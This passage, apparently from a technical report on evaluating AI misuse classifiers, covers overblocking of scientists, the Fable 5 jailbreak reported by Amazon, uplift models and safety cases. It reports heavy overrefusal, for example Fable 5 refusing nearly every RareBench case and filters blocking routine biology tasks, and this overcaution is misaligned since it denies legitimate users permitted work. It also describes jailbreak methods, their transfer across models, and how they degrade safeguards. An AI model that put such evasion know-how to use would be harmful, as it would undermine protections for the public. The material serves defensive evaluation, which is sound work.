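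### Comparing classifiers at equal blocking

If two classifiers block different shares of legitimate traffic, comparing their robustness is partly a comparison of their thresholds.

Sharma and colleagues set three limits on false positives for their improved system. On the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, its refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's. It could refuse at most 5% of WildChat's single-message conversations. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, its refusal rate could be at most five percentage points higher than the unguarded model's.

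Cunningham and colleagues limited refusals on WildChat to 0.1%, but blocking rates still differed in production, where the paired input and output classifiers refused almost twice as much traffic as the exchange classifier.

The pair therefore blocked more and still had more vulnerabilities per attempt, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain its weakness. The final system's advantage over the two-stage cascade is less clear, because it refused about 40% more traffic than the cascade, which may explain some of the difference in vulnerabilities.

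A developer can also choose a threshold that looks acceptable only because of a lucky sample. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, avoids this by requiring the upper confidence limit on the blocking rate, rather than the observed rate, to stay within a fixed budget. With 10,000 legitimate conversations and a budget of 0.1%, a developer could accept at most four blocks, instead of the ten that the observed rate would allow. The limit would be stricter if the developer tried several thresholds.

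Even this holds only for traffic that resembles the sample. Two of Mahato's configurations met a 20% budget for wrongly blocked requests on one set of laboratory questions, but on 104 harmless questions from another source, the upper limits on the share wrongly blocked were 51.8% and 40.9%.

Some evaluators combine both kinds of error in one score. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, use Youden's J:

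J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

One evaluation used 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with a harmless, borderline or potentially dangerous target protein. The rest of the task stayed much the same, so differences in refusals should come mainly from the target. Across 19 models, overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than its predecessors', with no improvement in refusing the dangerous version. A high refusal rate can therefore come from indiscriminate blocking.

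J weights both error rates equally, which can be misleading when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a new threshold raises the refusal rates for dangerous and legitimate requests by one percentage point each. J stays the same, but the developer blocks about 100,000 more legitimate requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous requests concern a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but the developer can't use J to decide whether it is.

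A combined score can also leave out a type of error. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which reports tests of commercial filters from early 2025, bases half of its score on false positives on plainly worded harmless requests. Some of the filters flagged anything written in the style of a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. The score excluded harmless requests in that style, so this fault didn't affect the ranking.

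### From 44% to 0.05% of traffic

Published refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers have fallen enormously, but the figures measure different things.

| Figure | System | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | Prototype from the 2024 bounty programme, for CBRN | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 1.74% | Improved version, for CBRN | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 0.38% | Improved version, for chemical weapons only | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model, in percentage points, on 5,000 conversations |
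| 0.05% | Final 2026 system, for CBRN | Share of queries flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

Anthropic's summary of the 2026 work describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The earlier figure covers a narrower domain, so in that respect the comparison understates the improvement. The earlier figure is also imprecise, because 0.38% of 5,000 conversations is only 19, which gives a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points.

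The change of unit, by contrast, might make the improvement look larger than it is for someone who has long conversations. The 2025 study sampled conversations, while the 2026 study counted queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. If each query has a 0.05% chance of being blocked, a conversation with ten queries has up to a 0.5% chance of at least one block.

The 0.05% figure also comes from a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores real traffic without blocking anything. Once blocking is on, users may rephrase a blocked request and be blocked again, which would raise the rate.

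Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts at misuse. To estimate the false-positive rate, people would have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges and count the legitimate ones.

These differences are far too small to explain the fall from 44% to well under 1% since the prototype, so they don't cast doubt on the overall improvement. They matter when a developer uses the figures to compare two systems that both block very little.

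### The burden on chemists and biologists

The overall block rate is an average across groups of users, weighted by how much traffic each group sends. If professional biologists send 0.1% of queries and the classifier blocks 40% of theirs, this adds only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. A system that blocks 0.05% of traffic could therefore be almost unusable for these biologists.

Both of Anthropic's studies found signs of this. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although the probe and the classifiers each refused 0.1% of WildChat.

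*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Fable 5 refused biomedical questions. In July 2026, the model refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which asks about research abstracts. On RareBench, which asks for diagnoses of rare diseases, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of these sets.

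The refused questions weren't especially hard. On MedQA, all three other models correctly answered 83% of the questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Rewording the RareBench prompt more neutrally recovered only 9% of the refused cases. Anthropic's documentation described a weaker model answering in Fable 5's place, but Okonkwo and colleagues found no sign that this had happened. An evaluator should record what the user receives after a block, because an empty reply is less useful to a doctor than a slightly worse answer.

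These results predate the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier, which Anthropic says reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The improvement also differs between groups, mainly helping students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. The system still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

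Other developers' models can also block a lot of ordinary science. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and most combinations refused the routine tasks more often. Providers' filters caused most of the refusals. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself refused 4%.

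The test was especially hard for filters that respond to wording, because the routine tasks often mentioned pathogens or toxins, while the hazardous ones avoided obvious warning words and hid the danger in attached data. Wintermute and colleagues also caution that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so a developer might block some of them on purpose. An evaluator should count a block as a false positive only if the developer's rules allow the request, and should separately report any legitimate work that the rules forbid.

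Heavy blocking of legitimate biology questions is avoidable. Mahato found that provider refusals affected 33.1% of these questions for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for Gemini 3.5 or o4-mini. This comparison doesn't show how well Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini resist misuse. *BioTIER* (2026) examined both kinds of refusal, of high-risk requests and of biology in general, across 52 models and concluded that models can increase the first without increasing the second.

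The evaluator can measure how wrongful blocking affects the groups closest to the restricted topic by testing a separate set of legitimate requests from each. For the sourdough ban, the groups might be professional bakers, people with wheat allergies and brewers. A few hundred requests from each group would reveal wrongful blocking that could go unnoticed in a million ordinary conversations.

### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers

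Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits; low-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems; and harmless work, such as debugging. The classifiers should block everything in the first two groups. Anthropic would rather allow most requests in the last two, but the classifiers still block many low-risk requests and some harmless ones.

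These unnecessary blocks make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company expected the larger margin to frustrate users, but accepted that so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

A classifier's safety margin makes the attack success rate harder to interpret, because a successful attack may unlock only harmless work. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and considered the jailbreak minor because it judged that the method had unlocked only routine defensive work.

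Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. For Fable 5.1, released in September, the company kept a wide margin because the model was better at cyber tasks. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

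Counting every request that gets past the classifier as a successful attack makes a system with a wide margin look weaker, because there are more harmless answers to extract. Counting every block in the margin as an error makes the classifier look less accurate than its developer intended. It is better to assign each test request to a group and report results by group. In the sourdough example, the developer might deliberately block many questions about ordinary yeast bread but want every question about cakes answered.

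The developer has to define the groups before the test. Otherwise it could dismiss an embarrassing jailbreak as within the margin, or describe an accidental block as intentional. The report should also include deliberate blocks in the total, because they burden users just as accidental ones do.

### The minimum a report should state

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the rates and compare them with another system's. The table uses invented figures to show the minimum level of detail for the sourdough classifier.

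| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4, blocking threshold 0.5, account bans off, unchanged throughout the test |
| Attackers and effort | 60 testers, 1,200 hours and 150,000 attempts, two-thirds of them by script; the longest effort was 90 hours |
| Definition of a serious finding | One person gets at least five of the eight questions answered at half the helpful-only model's level of detail |
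| Serious findings | Two, from different testers; 0.013 per thousand attempts (95% interval 0.002 to 0.048), or 3% of testers (0.4% to 11.5%) |
| Best results | Six questions for the best tester, seven for all testers combined |
| Time | The two successful testers needed 35 and 70 hours; half of the others stopped within 12 hours |
| Grading | A baker read and confirmed all 11 answers behind the two findings |
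| Overall blocking | 60 of 100,000 ordinary conversations (0.06%), of which reviewers judged 48 legitimate |
| Blocking in the most affected group | 45 of 500 permitted questions from professional bakers (9%) |
| Deliberate blocking | 150 of 500 questions about yeast bread (30%) |

A developer can publish every figure in such a table without revealing the target questions, the rubrics or any of the attacks.

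## From test results to a release decision

Suppose a red-team campaign ends with one serious finding, a jailbreak that took the tester 30 hours to develop. If the same jailbreak works on other questions, those 30 hours are less than four working days and would hardly discourage someone who expects to spend six months on a weapon. But if an attacker needed another 30 hours for every question, 100 questions would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A developer can't tell from the 30 hours alone which case it faces.

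The developer also has to estimate how many attackers would put up with the delay and how much harm they could do. Clymer and colleagues work through these steps for a hypothetical developer whose unprotected model could help novices cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count a project as an attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

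### From red-team hours to an evasion curve

Threat specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real project would need. The team building the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the classifier to them. Red teamers try to get the requests answered in any order, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The results give a curve for each red teamer, showing requests answered against evasion time.

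The shape of this curve distinguishes the two situations above. The curve stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, but it climbs slowly throughout if the attacker needs a new jailbreak for each request.

Account bans need a separate test so that red teamers can keep working. In the main test, the system only notifies them when it would have banned them, and the developer adds the time needed to replace each account to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and specialists adjust that figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. Suppose a tester spends 60 hours on 20 requests and would have lost four accounts. If replacing an account takes 15 hours, the developer adds 60 hours, and the curve shows 120 hours.

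The developer then combines the curves and extends them to cover the whole project, but this extrapolation can be badly wrong. Suppose a tester gets 30 of 100 sourdough requests answered in nine days, and by then has found a method that works on all 100. The other 70 requests need no further evasion, so the correct figure is nine days. Extrapolating in a straight line would give 30 days.

If evading the safeguards takes more time than the answers would save, specialists can easily judge without further modelling that the assistant is little use to an attacker. For less clear results, Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model, which estimates how much expected harm the assistant adds each year.

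### The uplift model

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Threat specialists |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Threat specialists |
| f(t) | Probability density of the time t that people are willing to spend on an attempt | Threat specialists |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Threat specialists |
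| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with the unprotected assistant | Specialists, using capability tests |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to the unprotected assistant | Specialists, using capability tests |
| r | Number of requests answered so far | – |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the protected assistant | Calculated from the other entries |

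The added harm, or uplift, U is the difference between the expected yearly harm with the protected assistant and without any assistant:

U = R_post − R_none

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

Each integral covers all times from zero upwards and averages the chance of success over people with different amounts of patience. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for R_none, but its definitions call for p_none.)

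The red team's results enter through one equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this model, safeguards only delay a novice. A novice using the unprotected assistant takes r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards on, the same novice takes E(r) days longer and then has the same chance of success.

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers to bake a forbidden sourdough loaf and asks for five a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evasion adds 30 days, it takes 50. Suppose also that 40% of novices would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, and that half of those who get all 100 answers succeed, while nobody succeeds with fewer. With 50 attempts a year, the expected number of loaves is

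without safeguards: 50 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 10

with safeguards: 50 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 2.5

The safeguards reduce the risk from the assistant to a quarter of its original level. If novices would have baked one loaf a year without any assistant, the uplift falls from 9 loaves a year to 1.5, a sixth of its original level.

This calculation gives every novice the same 30-day delay, but E(r) is a random variable in the model because some people find jailbreaks much faster than others. Suppose half of the novices get past the safeguards almost immediately and half need 60 days, so the average is still 30 days. If 4% of novices would persist for 80 days, the share who finish is (40% + 4%) / 2 = 22%, and the safeguards reduce the risk only to 55% of its original level. An evaluator should therefore use the whole set of curves, because the average can hide the fast attackers who account for most of the risk.

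The equation can also put p_post below p_none when evasion is very slow. A real novice would then carry on without the assistant, so the evaluator should treat p_none as the minimum for p_post.

### A jailbreak that everyone can use

If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, E(r) falls to nearly zero for everyone who finds it. In the sourdough example, the time needed drops back from 50 days to 20, and the expected number of loaves rises from 2.5 a year to 10.

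Risk takes time to rise after safeguards fail, because novices still have to do the rest of the work. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which novices start at random times and the safeguards suddenly stop working. Anyone partway through an attempt keeps their progress and continues at the speed they would have without safeguards. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's threshold.

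The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem. It can repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. In the simulation, the one-month limit leaves the developer about two months to notice the jailbreak. A small group that kept its method secret might go undetected for longer, though the method would also help fewer people.

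The three-month figure comes from illustrative settings, so other projects need their own simulation. Suppose the threshold in the sourdough example is four loaves a year. A novice who starts when the jailbreak appears finishes in 20 days, and one who already has 50 answers needs only ten more. The risk would pass the threshold within a month. Anthropic usually takes one to ten days to adjust its classifiers, which would probably be fast enough here if it noticed the jailbreak immediately.

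The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. That may be too optimistic, since news of a working jailbreak could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that AI help with planning could increase both the number of capable attackers and the number of attempts they complete. It also considers cases where nobody would make an attempt without AI. The uplift model can't represent these differences because it uses the same a with and without the assistant.

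### Anthropic's N-step model

The simplified model that Sharma and colleagues used, with its 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, also connects red-team results to harm. All N steps of a project must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one, which the attacker gets in the other 40% of cases. The average chance of completing a step is then

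0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the classifiers reduce the chance of completing the project by a factor of

(0.95 / 0.77)ᴺ

The attacker's average chance of success falls by a factor of about 8 for 10 steps and about 36,000 for 50 steps. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of five orders of magnitude for 50 steps. The median attacker gets 20 half-detailed answers, which would reduce the chance of success by a factor of 1.9²⁰, or about 376,000. The average chance falls by less because a few lucky attackers get detailed answers far more often than the median attacker. Expected harm depends on the average, so 36,000 is the better figure for a risk estimate.

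Both figures depend on the steps being independent. Suppose instead that a jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting detailed answers at every step, and otherwise gets half-detailed answers at every step. The chance of a detailed answer at any one step is the same as before, but the attacker now has about 60% of the unprotected chance of success, so the classifiers reduce the risk by a factor of only 1.7. Real jailbreaks probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

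Sharma and colleagues also note that non-experts can recover from some mistakes by asking again. If an attacker could make two independent tries at every step, the 50-step reduction would fall from 36,000 to about 190. They call the model illustrative, and an evaluator shouldn't put its output into a risk estimate. They say the 60% may be too high, partly because it comes from the best of more than 100 participants.

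In the N-step model, safeguards make answers worse, and extra time doesn't help the attacker. In the uplift model, safeguards delay the attacker but leave the answers as good as before. If a jailbreak is slow to find and also makes the answers worse, safeguards reduce risk in both ways, and using either model alone would underestimate the benefit.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a version that avoids some of these problems. Like the uplift model, it multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, but it makes each stage's chance of success conditional on completing the earlier stages. It also allows for alternative routes through a stage. For example, if a baker has a 50% chance of learning to shape dough from the assistant and an independent 50% chance of learning it from a book, the chance of learning it from at least one of them is 75%.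 Blocking the assistant would reduce that chance to 50%, a drop of only a third.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. It is the written justification in the final step of the AI Security Institute's process. A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues assume that the model has such capabilities, so the argument has to depend on the safeguards.

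The table sets out their main claims in simplified form.

| Claim | Evidence | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known pathway. | Specialists' reading of capability tests | Expert judgement |
| The test requests represent what novices would ask. | Specialists' assessment | Expert judgement |
| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the released ones. | Comparison of the two set-ups | Technical records and expert judgement |
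| Red teamers are more capable than novices on average, with enough resources and motivation. | Hiring, pay and access rules | Campaign records |
| The model behaves the same in tests as after release. | Arguments against hidden changes in behaviour | Expert judgement |
| The time added for account bans is a cautious estimate. | A second red team, with adjustments for illegal methods | Red teaming and expert judgement |
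| The uplift model and its inputs are cautious. | Specialists' assessment | Expert judgement |
| The model gives an upper limit on risk for at least a month after a sudden failure. | Simulation | Expert judgement |
| The forecast risk is below the threshold. | Evasion curves and the uplift model | Red teaming and expert judgement |
| The developer will correct problems within a month and keep the safeguards running. | Written policies | The developer's commitments |

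Red teaming directly supports only a few of these claims. Thousands of hours of it can measure E(r) well, but the total risk can remain very uncertain because specialists still have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how patient attackers are.

The claim about the tested safeguards also depends on a judgement. After release, the developer fixes known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it does so every 24 hours or after every three answered requests, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues consider this cautious because specialists think a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. But a novice who found a universal jailbreak after release might collect 100 answers in an afternoon and use them over the following months. This couldn't happen in the test, because the developer would fix the jailbreak after the third answer. Saved answers would still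 be less useful than continued access, since the novice couldn't ask about problems that came up later.

Specialists' estimates are hard to check, but an evaluator can test whether reviewers notice bad ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers changed three estimates in a cyberattack scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned an expert reviewer that the scenario might contain false values. In all three cases, the reviewer's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. This is mildly encouraging, but the experiment involved only one reviewer, who knew to look for errors, and it can't show that the original estimates were right.

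### Stress-testing the argument

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends red teaming the safety case itself, whereas most red teams try to get forbidden answers. Once the safety case is complete, the developer picks out its key assumptions, and testers look for situations in which those assumptions fail. If testers find any, the developer decides whether the case still holds or the safeguards need more work.

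The developer's argument might assume that the sourdough classifier detects any request about keeping a starter alive. Testers would search for requests that it misses, even if the answers wouldn't be enough to bake a whole loaf. A missed request might not count as a serious vulnerability in an ordinary campaign, but it would show the developer which part of the argument to repair.

The same method can test assumptions unrelated to jailbreaks. To check whether novices benefit from only a few answers a day, the developer could have novices learn a harmless craft with an unprotected assistant and record how they use it. If some of them collected all their instructions on the first day, the developer would have to revise that assumption in the uplift model.

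*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also recommends testing every route to the model's capabilities, including services that let customers retrain the model on their own data. A curve measured by testing in a chat window doesn't apply to someone who can weaken the safeguards by retraining the model.

Because real attackers may put in much more effort than testers, the Google DeepMind team suggests giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or more lenient blocking thresholds. If testers can't beat a classifier that blocks only scores above 0.7, they would probably fail against the release version, which blocks scores above 0.5. Success at 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the release version might have blocked the attack. The developer can replay the attack at 0.5 and, if the classifier blocks it, ask the tester to adapt it.

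Nobody knows how much extra effort such an advantage is worth. A lenient threshold might make up for a month of missing effort or only a day. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that the field lacks well-developed methods for turning stress-test results into a number that could settle a release decision, and expects early safety cases to depend heavily on qualitative evidence.

### Where the argument is weakest

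The uplift model depends on figures that nobody can measure well, because an evaluator can't survey people who intend to build weapons. In the sourdough example, the safeguards cut risk to an eighth if 5% of novices would persist for 50 days, but only to half if 20% would. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They add that developers should be careful when a conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

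An error in a or D changes the estimated risk by the same factor with or without safeguards, so a developer can compare two classifiers without knowing either value. The developer needs both values for a release decision, because that requires comparing the total risk with a fixed threshold.

When inputs are uncertain, reporting a central estimate and a range is more informative than choosing cautious values. It also helps to state which inputs affect the estimate most. If a developer overestimates each of five multiplied inputs by a factor of two, the final estimate is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues warn that an overly cautious evaluation can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

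The argument is much weaker for harms that need only a few requests. If a novice needed five answers instead of 100, and evasion took the same time per answer, the safeguards would lengthen one day of work to two and a half. Hardly anyone would give up over that delay, and a response that took a month would come far too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. Anthropic avoids the problem by assuming that the attacker's project takes weeks or months. Where that assumption fails, the evaluator would need to test how often an attacker can get a single dangerous answer, and the classifier would have to block nearly every attempt.

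When a domain has many routes to harm, no set of test requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If red teamers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the others. The developer has to justify that inference with experiments or specialists' assessments.

Attackers may also be more skilled than the red team. The safety case requires red teamers to be better than novices on average, which is a reasonable standard for novices working alone. It doesn't cover experts who want to cause harm themselves, so the developer would need a separate argument for them. Experts can also share a jailbreak with novices. Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team should include skilled contractors and bounty hunters, keep working after release, and have the means to find or buy the same jailbreaks that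 novices could. The contractors shouldn't own shares in the company, because that would give them a reason to let the model pass. These measures help with jailbreaks that are for sale or widely shared, but an expert who quietly helps one novice could still go unnoticed.

### Making the decision

No leading developer has published a release decision that follows this method from start to finish. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level, such as the ability to help people with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm with CBRN weapons. An internal governance body must judge the remaining risk acceptable before any external release. The framework acknowledges that such assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

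When Google assesses the remaining risk, it may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. It may also consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add less risk. In the uplift model, a rival's unprotected assistant would raise p_none and so reduce U, even if the developer's classifier stayed the same.

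This reasoning is correct for a single release, but if every developer used it, each could justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others'. A developer should therefore also report its model's absolute risk, meaning the risk it would pose if no similar model existed. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers both absolute and marginal risk.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It concerns risks during training, but the difficulty applies at least as much to misuse, where the outcome also depends on what unknown attackers will do.

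A developer can still use an imperfect model to see which uncertainties matter for the decision. The table shows these uncertainties for the sourdough classifier, with a threshold of four loaves a year.

| What changes | Days to finish | Share who persist | Expected loaves per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (central estimate) | 50 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Evasion takes 9 days instead of 30 | 29 | 30% | 7.5 |
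| There are twice as many attempts | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Twice as many novices persist for 50 days | 50 | 20% | 5 |
| A universal jailbreak is freely available | 20 | 40% | 10 |

The central risk estimate is below the threshold, but every change in the table raises it above the threshold. A developer that released the model based on that estimate alone would be relying on all of its guesses being about right.

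More red-teaming could settle only how long evasion takes. The developer could bring back the tester who got 30 answers in nine days and find out whether the same method works on the other 70. If it does, the classifier isn't ready. If it doesn't, the developer still has to allow for more attempts or more patient attackers, by strengthening the classifier or by first releasing the model only to vetted customers. To cover a doubling of both, the developer would need to lower the central estimate to one loaf a year.

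## Retesting after release

A red-team result applies to one version of a system, attacked by a limited group of people for a limited time. After release, many more people can attack it and share what they find, while the developer keeps changing the system. An evaluator therefore has to decide before release which events will require a new test, and the developer needs a way to handle jailbreaks that other people find.

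### When to test again

A jailbreak written for one model can also work on later models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain. The study tested the model's built-in safeguards, so it isn't evidence about classifiers, but rerunning that old attack before release would have revealed the failure.

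Attackers can also teach each other. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. With such training, someone with no scientific background could be a competent jailbreaker.

The UK AI Security Institute recommends retesting a released system after significant changes to it, such as new tools, longer inputs or a service that lets customers retrain the model. It also recommends retesting after outside developments, such as new software for running AI agents or newly discovered ways around safeguards. The table shows how this advice applies to a misuse classifier.

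| What changes | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The main model | All saved attacks, with the answers graded again, then a short campaign with new attackers |
| The classifier or its threshold | Saved attacks and the false-positive tests |
| A new tool, longer inputs or a retraining service | New attacks by testers who can use the feature |
| A new product or partner platform | A few prompts that the classifier should block, then attacks on anything that works differently there |
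| Someone publishes a new kind of jailbreak | That method on every target question |
| Nothing, for a set period such as three months | Saved attacks, plus some hours with new attackers |

The last row matters because attackers keep learning even when the developer changes nothing. A model's behaviour can also change without an announcement, as SecureBio found when it ran the same biology prompts a month apart.

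### Checking a patch

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer usually retrains the classifier on it. Replaying the reported prompt then shows only that the classifier has learned that prompt, so the evaluator also needs to test variants that apply the same method with different wording and to other target questions.

Suppose a tester gets six of the eight sourdough questions answered. The evaluator writes 60 variants of the attack, gives the developer 30 for training and keeps the other 30. If the retrained classifier blocks all of the first 30 but only 21 of the reserved ones, it has mostly learned the wording of the training variants. Even if it blocks all the reserved variants, the true failure rate on similar ones could be about 10%, by the 3/n rule. The tester who found the jailbreak should then get several hours to adapt it, because they know best which parts of the prompt matter.

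The patch also needs the usual regression and false-positive tests. For example, Anthropic's patch for the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon reported blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but caused more false positives. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. An evaluator should grade those answers, because their quality matters more than the 99% figure.

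Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong. An outside retest is valuable because the developer has an interest in finding that the patch works. As with any red-team test, readers would need to know how much effort went into this one to judge its result.

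### Triage and the draft severity scale

The developer has to reproduce a reported jailbreak on the current version and find out which safeguard failed before deciding how urgent the report is. It then tries the method on other target questions, grades the answers against a helpful-only model's, and checks whether weaker models would give the same help. These tests require the prompts used in the jailbreak. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company also requires customers' Fable data to be kept for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

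The dispute shows what can happen when a government and a developer disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. The government imposed export controls three days after release, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users for nearly three weeks, even though it considered the jailbreak minor.

Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The developer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

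| Axis | What raises the score | What a CBRN version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have. | A comparison with what the attacker in the requirement, often a novice, could do otherwise |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of attack. | A count of the target questions or project steps it covers |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and less skill with AI. | The same measure, with a separate judgement of the practical work that remains |
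| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find. | Little change |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Otherwise, the developer can raise the initial level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, if no fix is available soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

Anthropic wrote the scale for cyber misuse, and its capability axis would need the most work before anyone used the scale for CBRN weapons. The axis gives the highest score to answers that match or greatly speed up an expert's work, and a lower score if the user needs expertise to pick out the good answers. For CBRN weapons, developers worry a great deal about novices, so a jailbreak that teaches an expert nothing could still be very serious if it gets a novice through a whole project. The lower score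 for answers that take expertise to sort also suits CBRN weapons, since novices can't sort them.

The baseline for capability gain also changes with time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have scored highly, but would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Public knowledge of a software flaw also lets defenders fix it, but knowing how to make a poison doesn't protect people in the same way, so a score of zero would be much less reassuring for a poison. As with marginal risk, a rival's unprotected model could reduce the score of a serious failure to zero, so a CBRN scale should record absolute danger too.

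Breadth transfers more easily. Anthropic notes that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack, which is also why universal jailbreaks are a concern in CBRN. But one answer about a bottleneck step might matter more than ten about easy steps, so a simple count of answers would sometimes need to be adjusted upward.

Attacks also develop at different speeds. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A weapons project that takes months leaves more time to respond, and the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case allows itself a month. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it confirms the jailbreak, and it is setting up a team to watch the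 main reporting channels around the clock.

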